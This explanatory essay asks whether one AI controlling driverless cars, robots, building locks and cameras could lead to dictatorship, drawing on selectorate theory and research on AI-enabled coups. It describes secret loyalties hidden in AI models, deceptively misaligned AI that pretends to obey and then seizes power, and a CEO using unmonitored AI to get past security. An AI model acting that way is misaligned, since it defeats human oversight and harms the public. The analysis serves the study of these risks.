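# One AI in control of robots, infrastructure and surveillance: could it lead to dictatorship?

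## The scenario and the terms it needs

Software already drives taxis, carries parcels along pavements and sets the heating in office blocks. Researchers call such software embodied AI when it has a body that can sense and move. Public debate about it has mostly concerned jobs, as Liu observes in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026). A smaller literature concerns power, and in particular the risk that one AI system, or one operator acting through it, comes to run so many of a society's machines that people can no longer check how those machines are used. That could make a dictatorship easier to set up and harder to end. It could also, less noticeably, make a society more uniform.

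In an imaginary city, one AI system dispatches all the driverless cars. It also directs the delivery robots and the robots that guard shops and car parks, runs the locks, lifts and heating of most large buildings, and reads the street cameras. Each part of this city has a working counterpart somewhere. An AI system in that position, or an operator who commands through it, is a *single controller*. The cars are a *fleet*, meaning many machines that run the same software and take orders from one operator. Their maker can change every car's behaviour overnight by sending new software through the network, which is called an *over-the-air update*.

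### What each kind of control adds

Control of driverless cars gives some control over people's movement. The California DMV, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), announced rules that let local emergency officials clear driverless cars from an area with an electronic message. The state's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, gives a manufacturer two minutes from receipt to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Fire crews have good reason to want this, but the same message would also work around a courthouse or a rally, which would otherwise take a shift of police officers to cordon off. Police might stop individual cars in the same way. The legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who points out that traffic stops are the most common contact most American adults have with the police, asks in *Automated Seizures* (2019)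 what happens to the law on these stops once they are remote and automatic.

Robots add physical force. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) lists machines that already deliver packages, patrol public spaces as guards and look after people in elder-care homes, and stresses that a robot, unlike a chatbot, can hit or cut someone. Even a delivery robot, though a weak weapon, can block a doorway, and it has no relatives in the crowd who might make a human guard hesitate. Robots that run on language models also inherit the models' vulnerability to jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's safety rules), so an intruder might take control of machines that somebody else bought.

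*Building automation* is the software that runs a building's heating, lighting, locks, lifts and alarms. Whoever controls it can decide who gets into a flat, an office, a union hall or a pharmacy. They can also force people out by turning off the heating in a cold winter, though this takes longer than locking them out. A landlord who can do this may not need bailiffs to remove a tenant.

Cameras show where people went, with whom and how often. The kinds of control overlap here, since driverless cars and patrol robots carry cameras too. Perlo and colleagues argue that a mobile machine with many sensors can gather information that a fixed camera can't. Someone inside a government or a company who got hold of these data streams could follow people's movements round the clock and use what they learned to suppress dissent.

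On its own, each of these systems is poorly suited to targeting one person. A car operator who doesn't know who is riding can only stop everybody, and a camera that recognises a face changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Combined, they can single people out. Suppose the controller wants to keep a tenants' organiser away from a meeting. A camera identifies her as she leaves home, the car she ordered arrives forty minutes late, and the door of the hall rejects her pass. In an ordinary city, this would involve a camera operator, a taxi firm, a caretaker and probably a police officer, any of whom might ask for a warrant or ring a newspaper. The delay and the rejected pass also look like bad luck. People would notice a district being closed to traffic, but ten thousand late cars, spread over a month and aimed at selected people, may never be reported. Researchers at the RAND Corporation,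 a policy institute, anticipated part of this in 2015. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *When Should Cops Be Allowed To Take Control of Self-Driving Cars?*, they wrote that they could readily imagine abuses unless someone tightly controlled both the remote command of vehicles and the release of personal details about the people inside.

There are legitimate reasons to connect these systems. The same sequence that delays the organiser could clear a street for an ambulance and unlock the doors of a burning building. How much power the connected system confers depends on what alternatives people have. A late car is a minor problem for someone who can cycle to the hall and open it with a metal key. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), call the loss of such alternatives technological dependency and count it among the things that could make concentrated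 power permanent.

### Who would hold the power

A single controller could be a company or its head, a government or its head, or the AI system itself. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar distinction in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He treats an AI system that acts on its own goals as one risk, and a dictator or "rogue corporate actor" who gains dominance through an obedient system as another. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replies that if a system could take over, whoever controls it could too. So the machinery may well be the same in every case, but the ways of holding the controller accountable are very different.

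Power is *unaccountable* when its holder doesn't have to explain how they use it and the people subject to it can't correct or remove them. A company isn't elected, but its customers can leave, a regulator can fine it, and its board can dismiss the chief executive. A company's power over a city becomes unaccountable as these checks weaken, for instance because customers have no rival fleet to switch to, or because the regulator's own offices use the company's locks. The AI Now Institute argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the public can't hold the AI industry to account without first confronting the power these firms already have over the infrastructure of public life.

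A government starts with more formal checks on it and more dangerous tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four technologies that Amodei thinks autocracies could turn on their own citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda over years, and strategic advice from AI. The Decoder reports that his main concern with the weapons and the strategic advice is too few "fingers on the button." If no people are involved in carrying out an order, nobody can refuse it or testify about it later. A head of government who can rule by such orders is no longer constrained by courts and parliaments, even if both still sit.

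The usual terms for accountability fit an AI system badly, since nobody can sue it or vote it out. Holding it to account means that engineers can find out why it acted, and can retrain it or switch it off. A city could lose that ability even if the AI never rebels, because the people in charge will hesitate to switch it off if doing so also strands the ambulances. Perlo and colleagues describe a milder gap in accountability that may arrive sooner, in which a highly autonomous surgical robot removes a healthy organ and nobody knows whom to blame or how to collect damages.

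In real cases, more than one party may hold control. A police force might own its patrol robots while the manufacturer keeps the power to update them, which makes it unclear which of them is the controller. Safeguards against one party can also strengthen another. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, that closer government oversight of AI companies makes a power grab by a company harder but one by officials easier.

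### Concentration, dictatorship, coup

Stead and Hobbs take their definition of power from the sociologist Max Weber: an actor has power if it can get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. *Power concentration* is a shift of the ability to make and enforce decisions from many people to few, and it often happens without AI. They reserve "extreme AI-driven power concentration" for cases that meet three conditions. AI has to enable one actor or a small group to gain the power. That actor or group has to use it to severely disempower a majority of people. And the result has to entrench itself, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

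The controller of the imaginary city meets the condition about gaining power, and perhaps neither of the others. If it routes the cars well and opens doors to everyone entitled to enter, it has so far disempowered nobody, because Stead and Hobbs hold that power does harm only when someone exercises it against others. That seems a little generous, since a tenant is likely to watch what she says if someone else controls her front door, well before anyone locks it. The threshold also excludes much that deserves to be called dictatorship, because a tyrant could take over a single country without a majority of the world's people losing anything.

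A dictatorship is a state ruled by one person or a small group whom the public has no lawful way to remove. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* reports that V-Dem, a democracy research institute, classes about half the world's countries as autocratic and a fifth as closed autocracies, where citizens don't get to vote for party leaders or legislators.

A country can become a dictatorship suddenly or slowly. A coup is an illegal seizure of the state by a small group. In an *AI-enabled coup*, the group's AI systems do work that once needed many supporters. In *democratic backsliding*, people already in office gradually weaken elections, courts and the press, often by legal means. Hadshar notes that mature democracies almost never suffer coups, and that backsliding all the way to dictatorship happens but is rare. This history is fairly reassuring for rich democracies, so anyone who fears either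 outcome there has to show that AI changes the odds.

Hadshar also describes a scenario that fits neither word. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagines Americans still voting, but for whoever offers the best material handouts, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Qureshi, her interviewer, asks whether elections would then "continue to matter at all." This may be the most natural course for a company that runs a country's machines, since it would not need to take over parliament.

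### Where the idea comes from

The most abstract form of the idea is the *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. The controller of one city would not be a singleton, because the city is subject to a state and other states exist.

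Bostrom's account of what a singleton gains and loses partly carries over to smaller cases. A single agency can coordinate well enough to stop an arms race that rivals can't, but it loses the correction that comes from outside. A badly run state may fall behind its competitors, lose its people to emigration, or learn from neighbours that do better, and none of this can happen under a bad singleton. Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technology might make a singleton perpetually stable. He also thought that one would probably form eventually, and he didn't regard that as bad in itself.

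In the policy summary of his later paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* quotes, Bostrom writes that a general defence against certain catastrophic inventions would need real-time surveillance of the whole world. "Turnkey totalitarianism" is the danger that one government could build this apparatus for safety and a later one could use it to impose totalitarian rule.

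The economist Bryan Caplan approached the subject through history in *The totalitarian threat*, his essay in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited in 2008. Totalitarianism is a narrower term than dictatorship. Caplan uses the historian Richard Pipes's list of its features: an all-embracing official ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of communications and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. Such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan argues that the rulers needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power, and that they used most of it to remake how people behave.

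Hitler's regime fell within thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China both eased their repression after Stalin and Mao died. Econlib's *What the Future Holds* (2005) asks whether the worst of totalitarianism was inherently short-lived or ended early by luck. It argues that a totalitarian regime outlives its founder only if his heirs still believe in it, and that contact with freer countries makes some of them doubt. It therefore warns against any technology that solves this succession problem, and against any movement towards world government, which would leave no freer countries to raise those doubts.

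The technology Caplan discussed most was genetic testing, which a regime might use to keep sceptics out of the party. In a passage on Econlib, he writes that parents using genetic engineering would produce children about as varied as the parents' wishes, while a government would be much more likely to use it against individuality and dissent. That argument is about how many people control a technology, and it applies to cars and locks as well as to genes. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more. He admitted that this was guesswork, and in 2008 he told readers of his blog, Bet On It, that anyone whom the chapter made fearful was taking him too seriously.

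More recent versions of the scenario replace Caplan's genetics with AI. *Stable totalitarianism*, from 80,000 Hours, describes a dictator who leaves an AI system in charge of the state's military and surveillance, with orders to keep pursuing the same goals after the dictator's death. Much of the earlier writing on AI risk was about machines that escape human control, but since 2025 more researchers have turned to how people could seize power with machines that obey them, as in a Forethought report on AI-enabled coups. Hadshar counted only a few dozen people in the field, at a handful of organisations, and as of September 2025 she knew of one public grant round, worth $4 million. Perlo and colleagues extend the worry to robots. They argue that owners who no longer depend on workers have less reason to respond to them, that customers come to depend on the owners, and that the robots might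 eventually take part in a coup.

### The claims that need testing

Taken together, the case for concern makes four claims about the world:

1. Control over cars, robots, buildings and cameras is coming together in few hands.
2. Whoever holds joined-up control needs far less cooperation from other people.
3. A ruler who needs less cooperation can restrict political freedom further, and for longer.
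4. A single controller also narrows a society's diversity, both in how people live and in what they value.

The fear of dictatorship depends most on one AI controlling all these systems. If rival firms still run the cars and landlords still control their own locks, a would-be dictator has to capture or persuade each of them, much as before. Hadshar gives some reasons to expect power to stay spread out: commercial competition may keep strong AI in many hands, and people who have power now will fight to keep it. The risk also depends on speed. Liu uses "governance lag" to mean the gap between how fast embodied AI spreads and how fast public institutions can observe it and respond. Liu places this gap before the other harms because it determines whether anyone detects a concentration of power before it becomes entrenched.

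The claim about diversity depends less on the rest because it does not require a dictator. A well-meaning controller that gave everybody the same defaults might reduce diversity by accident. But single control does not necessarily have this effect. Bostrom pointed out that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own ends, and that a good one might deliberately preserve different societies within it as insurance against its own mistakes.

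## Why rulers have needed people, and what machines would change

The claim that joined-up control frees a ruler from other people's cooperation builds on the old observation that nobody rules alone. Rulers need people to collect the taxes, guard the palace and open the post. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) reports that the Stasi, East Germany's political police, towards the end employed around 90,000 people and used roughly 190,000 informants to watch about 16 million inhabitants. There was about one watcher for every 60 people, and any of the watchers might shirk, take a bribe or warn a neighbour. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI dramatically lowers the cost and labour of surveillance on this scale. Replacing the watchers with machines would also remove whatever restraint they exercised.

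### What rulers owe their supporters

The best-known formal account of this dependence is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate*, of size S, is everyone who has some formal part in choosing the ruler and can therefore hope for a place in the ruler's circle. The *winning coalition*, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler can't do without. In a country with universal suffrage, S is roughly the electorate and W perhaps half of it. In a one-party state, S might be the party's membership and W a few hundred officers and officials.

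A ruler can reward the coalition with public goods, such as courts and clean water, which everyone enjoys, or with private goods, such as cash and import licences, which go only to the coalition. A million dollars split among 200 officers comes to $5,000 each. Split among 20 million voters, it comes to five cents each, so a ruler who depends on that many people does better to build a clinic. People outside the coalition are therefore worse off when it is small, because the ruler has more reason to spend on private goods that they don't receive.

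The ratio of W to S affects how much the ruler can keep. Suppose a rival tries to lure away a member of the coalition. The rival can promise a great deal for this year, but after winning will pick a new coalition from the whole selectorate, and the defector's chance of a place in it is only about W/S. A stripped-down version of the model, with private payments only, makes the effect visible. Let R be the yearly revenue, g the yearly payment to each supporter, and δ (a number between 0 and 1) what a supporter thinks a dollar next year is worth today. The rival can offer at most the entire revenue in the first year, or R/W each. A supporter stays loyal if

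g/(1 − δ) ≥ R/W + (W/S) × δg/(1 − δ)

The left side is the value of receiving g every year forever, and the right side is the value of defecting. The smallest payment that satisfies the condition leaves the ruler with a share δ(1 − W/S)/(1 − δW/S) of the revenue. The ruler can pay supporters less when they are easier to replace, so this share rises as W/S falls. With δ at a half, the ruler keeps 9% when W/S is 0.9, a third when it is 0.5, and just under half when it is 0.01.

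Machines that do a supporter's work lower W, so the ruler keeps more and has less reason to pay for clinics. In this small model, though, shrinking the coalition reduces the ruler's total payout only up to a point. When δ is a half and W/S is close to zero, the ruler still pays out about half the revenue, because the rival can bid for the remaining supporters. Those few people become very rich. The ruler can stop paying only when there are no supporters left for the rival to bid for. Replacing the last ten supporters may therefore change a ruler's position more than replacing the ten thousand before them.

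The theory is about states, but automation can also shrink the coalition that a chief executive depends on, which is made up of directors, large shareholders and engineers who could easily move to a competitor.

### Loyal or able

The most able supporters are also the most dangerous to a ruler. A general who wins wars, for example, is well placed to stage a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to promote loyal but mediocre people, which leaves the state making poor decisions and coping badly with crises. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes two ways in which AI might let a ruler escape it. The post summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article by Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier.

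One way AI could help rulers control officials is by monitoring them more closely. If a local official suddenly spends more or holds different meetings, software can pick this up, and unlike a human informant it has no private reason to mislead the ruler. Zero Trust, a Chinese anti-corruption system, worked in this way until officials under its watch got rid of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, Feldstein counts help with "principal-agent loyalty problems" among the advantages of AI to autocrats. These problems arise when the agent carrying out a principal's orders knows more about the job than the principal does and wants something else. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) considers what this monitoring could mean for the public. Officials who stall, leak and refuse have quietly protected democracy, and an autocrat could use AI surveillance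 to find and remove them.

The other way is substitution. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters don't exist, and noted approvingly that they need no salary and that the police won't search their homes. They also won't protest as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she ran onto a live news broadcast with an anti-war sign shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In selectorate theory, monitoring reduces what a ruler must give supporters to keep them loyal, while substitution removes them from the coalition altogether. Replacing soldiers and police would matter more than replacing presenters, whom a ruler can easily do without.

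### Three risk factors for a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine what could happen if AI fully replaced the people rulers rely on. They assume AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 they considered such systems far beyond anything that existed, but plausible within five or ten years. They identify three risk factors, each of which removes the need for a different group of people.

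*Singular loyalty* is an AI system's obedience to one person rather than to a law or an institution. AI systems with this loyalty would replace soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an order. As an example of such a refusal, Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. They don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, since legislators and the press will push for systems that follow the law. But they worry that leaders will push for systems loyal to them, particularly in a crisis. In one of their scenarios, a government under threat from a rival power rushes robot soldiers into service. The makers have trained the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody has decided which takes priority when the two conflict.

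This requires machines that can do a soldier's or an official's whole job, and a government willing to deploy them in large numbers. Cost may not be much of an obstacle. Davidson and colleagues quote a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour, which could fall below $1 once factories produce them at scale. Blocking a street or guarding a door takes much less skill than an infantryman's job, so a fleet of civilian robots might become useful to a would-be dictator before any army automates, though it would have to face an army still made up of people.

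Singular loyalty could also help a ruler keep power after seizing it. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson recalls a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it, and the country could not function without those people's cooperation. A regime whose machines could run the ports and the tax office would have less to fear from a strike.

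A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one party while appearing to serve others. A plotter normally has to approach officers one at a time, and any of them may report the conversation. AI systems with a secret loyalty would replace these human conspirators, and the army or ministry would install the systems itself after its tests failed to detect the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues think an executive of a leading AI company is the most likely person to do this. The executive could have the company's AI workforce hide the loyalty in the next generation of systems, which would then hide it in the one after, until copies were running military hardware.

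The technical requirements are higher here. The system has to pursue someone's interests flexibly over a long period, which is harder than giving a few abnormal responses to pre-arranged inputs, as a backdoor does. It also has to get past auditors who may have powerful AI of their own. AI probably has to do most of the research inside the company too, since human engineers might notice what was going on. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, they considered the deception that researchers could train into a model basic and easy to discover. Experiments with hidden loyalties are needed to test how far that is still true.

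*Exclusive access* means that a few people have very capable AI and their opponents don't. The AI replaces expert staff, such as strategists, constitutional lawyers, propagandists, weapons scientists and hackers, and unlike them it could not resign and talk to a journalist. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that by 2030 the biggest AI company will have hardware capable of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an expert.

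Unlike the other two, this risk factor can arise even if the state hasn't put AI in its institutions, though machines already in service would give the plotters something to hack. It requires a wide lead over everyone else, which Davidson and colleagues think could result from rising development costs, government centralisation, or AI that speeds up its own research. If several companies sell similar models, the president's lawyers and the opposition's can consult equally good advisers, so exclusive access to one model gives little advantage.

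### Twenty commanders

Replacing many commanders with one AI model could make it much more likely that every unit obeys an order. Suppose, as an illustration, that a crackdown needs 20 unit commanders, each of whom obeys with probability 0.9 and decides independently of the others. All 20 obey with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If one AI model runs all 20 units and also obeys with probability 0.9, all 20 obey 90% of the time, because the same model decides for every unit. On average 18 units obey in either case, but with one model either all of them obey or none do. In practice, copies of the model might differ a little, because they would see different scenes.

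How much this helps the ruler depends on how many units the operation needs.

| Units that must obey | Twenty officers, each at 0.9 | One model at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 12% | 90% |
| At least 18 | 68% | 90% |
| At least 16 | 96% | 90% |
| At least 2 | almost 100% | 90% |

The bottom row matters because many coups have needed only a small part of the army. On AXRP, Davidson explains this using *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce that the army supports them, and if nobody contradicts the broadcast, the army does come to support them. If two units in 20 are enough, a plotter is slightly better off with human officers than with a single model that might refuse outright. Singh's account also undermines the assumption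 that officers decide independently, since they watch each other and tend to move together. A single model makes the most difference in operations that need nearly everyone, such as holding every district of a city for months.

If twenty officers each command an equal share of a force and one refuses an order, the ruler can send another unit. If a single model controls the whole force and refuses with probability 0.99, there is a 99% chance that no unit moves. If twenty officers each refuse independently with that probability, there is only an 82% chance that they all refuse. A model that reliably refuses can therefore block an order more effectively than any one officer, which is the best argument for building such a model.

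Still, a ruler can do things with a model that he can't do with an officer. Sounding out an officer about firing on a crowd is risky, because he may tell somebody. An operator can give a copy of the model the order a thousand times in private, rewording it until the model complies. An operator who controls the over-the-air updates could also replace a model that refuses by the next morning. The model's veto works only if someone other than the ruler decides what software the units run. Davidson thinks it might be entirely legal under current US law to program robot soldiers simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

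### What a ruler's AI can know

Rulers also need people for what they know, but frightened people conceal it. In what the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma, repression hides discontent from the dictator and so leaves him less secure. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model to qualify this idea. It finds that the dilemma arises when the regime is repressive enough to hide the dictator's popularity from the opposition as well. This can also protect the dictator, since opponents who can't tell how many people share their views may never act.

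The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that AI inherits the problem, even though it can sift everything that people write. The more people censor themselves, the less useful information remains in the data from which the AI learns, and the worse it performs. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Using an AI experiment and censorship data from China, he found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, and especially during political crises, when a regime needs it most. More data of the same kind did not easily fix this, but data from freer countries helped.

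This help from abroad affects how far the argument reaches, because a single dictatorship can use text from free countries, whereas a world government of the kind that Caplan feared would have no free countries to draw on. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes how text from democracies improves the tools of repression, and how censored text gets into AI that companies build in democracies. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) had already shown how censored text changes a language model. Yang and Roberts trained word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning by the words that appear near it, on two Chinese-language encyclopedias. The embeddings from Baidu Baike, which is subject to censorship, linked democracy, freedom and collective action to very different adjectives than the embeddings from Chinese Wikipedia did.

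Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, add that the errors can perpetuate themselves. They warn that AI can undermine autocratic regimes by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline Of Western Civilization, Optimized*). The ruler's beliefs shape what people dare to say, the AI learns from what they say, and its reports then confirm the ruler's beliefs. Henry Farrell returns to this in *Markets, Bureaucracy, Democracy, ... AI?* (2026) and remarks that these questions have received much less research than their importance deserves.

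Even if people were candid, an accurate surveillance system would still flag mostly innocent people, because active dissidents are rare. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand is right. The regime would miss more real opponents if it raised the threshold for a flag, and anger more innocent people if it lowered it. Local officials make the problem worse by adjusting the figures to match what their superiors want to hear.

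Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI can't remove this trade-off. That seems too strong as a claim about the arithmetic. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 instead of one in 100, there would be about ten false alarms alongside the ten real threats, and a police force could look into all 20. Cheap AI labour could also check thousands of flags that would overwhelm human analysts. Their point about adaptation holds up better, because people who learn what sets off the system will stop doing it. False alarms also anger the public, but a ruler with obedient machines may be able to ignore that anger.

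The data problem is most serious when the aim is to guess what people think. It matters much less to a single controller who already knows whom to obstruct. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising a known person in a controlled setting, and the tenants' organiser on her way to the meeting is a known person. Records of car journeys and door passes are also harder to fake than opinions, though people can leave their phones at home and walk.

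Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because somebody still has to carry out the coercion, and a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. This is a good objection to the idea that cameras alone make a dictatorship secure, but it is weaker against a controller who also commands the locks, cars and patrol robots, because those machines could carry out the coercion themselves.

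### The engineers who remain

Gunitsky and Schneier's main objection is that such machines need engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain them, and that this work is too technical for a ruler to judge. A dictator who automates to get rid of unreliable people therefore ends up depending on a smaller and more obscure group of them. Gunitsky and Schneier call these people *digital praetorians*, after the Roman imperial bodyguard, which auctioned off the empire in the second century.

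The praetorians have power because they can decide which threats the system flags and which reports it passes on to the ruler. Gunitsky imagines a future version of mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin's 2023 march on Moscow, in which the engineers have made a deal with the challenger. Alerts arrive a few hours late and a camera feed drops out at a critical moment, so the ruler learns of the mutiny too late to act.

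Gunitsky cites Russia as evidence that regimes already feel this dependence. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of February 2022, the Kremlin offered those who stayed conscription deferments and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their firms from taxes. When it mobilised reservists seven months later, it gave IT workers full waivers. Selectorate theory would predict such bribes. The engineers who matter are few, but so are the people who could replace them. If S includes only those people, W/S is high, which makes supporters expensive. The Russian case does not show engineers using their position against a ruler, which Gunitsky offers only as a scenario.

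Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it, so some of the people a ruler depends on to stay in power will be abroad. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ministry abroad that relied on those models to do its work would have lost them overnight. Renting therefore gives a foreign company, and the government that regulates it, a power over the ruler that no domestic coalition would have.

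None of this should be much comfort to the people such a ruler governs. The praetorians could install and remove emperors, but they didn't bring back the republic. Engineers who can shut off a dictator's surveillance limit what he can do, but they may well be as unaccountable to the public as he is. If they work for the company that made the system, their leverage could shift power from the government to the company.

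### If AI does the engineers' work

But sufficiently capable AI could maintain itself. Gunitsky spoke to a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI systems would soon be fully autonomous. Davidson and colleagues expect strong competitive pressure to push AI companies to automate their own research, so engineers would be among the first people replaced. In that case, the last ten supporters in the selectorate model would disappear, leaving a rival nobody to bribe.

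This reply assumes that AI can do all of the work, including physical work such as repairing data centres and replacing chips, and that the ruler owns those data centres or can at least keep a foreign supplier from shutting them down. It also assumes that the ruler can tell whom the self-maintaining system serves. People built its first version, or built the system that built it, and one of them may have given it a secret loyalty. A ruler who couldn't judge the engineers' work is unlikely to be better at judging the work of the AI that replaced them. He could ask another AI system to check, but then he would have to trust that system.

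The most important assumption is that the AI does what its operator wants, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. In their account, people who stage a coup with deceptively misaligned AI systems, which only pretend to share their goals, may succeed for a time, until the systems take power for themselves. Removing the engineers would remove the people best able to notice the deception.

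In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Scott Veitch reaches a related conclusion from the philosophy of law. He argues that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power that the law can't classify as legal or illegal, because the systems are not legal persons and their makers no longer determine what they do. As governments build it into their basic functions, they lose the ability to hold it to account, and he considers authoritarian states "just as vulnerable" as democracies.

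Veitch observes that sanctions neither motivate nor deter an autonomous system. This is quite relevant to a dictator, because he has relied on the threat of punishment to keep his officials obedient. Much of Veitch's argument concerns legal categories, which a dictator does not need, since he could always dismiss a minister without a court's permission.

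## Routes from control of machines to dictatorship, and how likely they are thought to be

Researchers have described at least five routes by which control of machines might lead to dictatorship. An officer or politician could stage a coup with automated forces, a company could build a force of its own, or an elected leader could automate the civil service. People could also lose their influence slowly without anyone planning it, or an AI system could itself end up in charge. None of this has happened, so the evidence consists of arguments, each no more convincing than its weakest step.

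### A coup with automated forces

A coup is the quickest route. First, an army has to hand so much of its work to robots and drones that the remaining soldiers can't stop the machines. The machines then have to obey the plotter, either because they were made loyal to the plotter, openly or secretly, or because the plotter hacked them. After that, the plotter still has to keep control of the country.

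The army's caution is the main obstacle to a coup of this kind, since officers have good reason to distrust weapons that might misfire or turn against them. Davidson and colleagues weigh this caution against competitive pressure. A general who wants five more years of testing has to consider that a rival may not wait. Such a coup is therefore more likely if the great powers are on bad terms while the technology matures.

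A civilian fleet might slow an army down, though it would not defeat one. A single controller could park driverless cars across the gates of every barracks and lock legislators out of their building. If soldiers tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, as Singh's work on coups suggests, a delay of a few hours might decide the outcome.

A successful coup gives its leaders control of only one country, but Davidson and colleagues think similar methods could be used to take over the world. They think anyone with that ambition might do best to seize the United States first, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI, and expand from there. By the same reasoning, a coup in a country that rents its AI from abroad would probably not spread beyond that country.

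### A company with its own force

Seizing power would be harder for a company because it starts without an army. It could manufacture weapons, or turn a fleet of guard robots into a militia with a remote software update, but it would then face a state with soldiers, prosecutors and the power to cut off its electricity. Companies are also still small compared with states. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP.

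Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, describes how an ambitious chief executive could take power without having to fight the state. The scenario assumes that researchers have learned to make AI do what its developers intend, but that checks on what a company trains into its models remain poor. The executive uses powerful, unmonitored AI assistants to get past the company's security and make successive models secretly loyal. Once customers deploy them, the models manipulate public debate and help bring about government-ordered mergers that neutralise the company's rivals.

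Members of the team behind the scenario gave guesses from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI doesn't take over by itself. The chance is higher if takeover by a small cabal also counts.

The scenario's two assumptions are in tension, because researchers who can reliably give an AI system a goal will probably also have better tools for detecting its goals. Those tools could expose the executive.

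### An elected leader who automates the administration

A head of government already commands the army and the police lawfully, but often can't control the officials underneath. In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office "and nothing will happen." The title refers to unitary executive theory, which holds that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who uses it. The Supreme Court has moved towards this view, but one person can't supervise nearly three million employees, and civil servants can delay, misread or quietly ignore orders they dislike.

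Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, argues that AI could remove this practical limit. Staff would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and route every memo, agenda and recommendation in the government through it. A president can attend to perhaps 20 or 30 big issues, but the model could also supply a presidential "opinion" on smaller ones, such as wetland permits or organic labels. The president would occasionally correct a sample of its decisions.

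A partial precedent dates from early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. It later used AI to assess whether the work employees described was essential. Rozenshtein points out that the same method could detect dissent, and that Meta couldn't refuse, because Llama is open source.

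The lecture also describes four ways in which AI could widen a president's powers:

- **Emergencies.** AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks could become a permanent threat, and courts usually defer to presidents in an emergency. The United States already has more than 40 continuing national emergencies.
- **Enforcement.** Congress wrote harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook most small offences. Software that finds every visa overstay would remove that leniency.
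- **Persuasion.** The First Amendment doesn't restrict the government's own speech, so a president could send every citizen a different message, in any volume.
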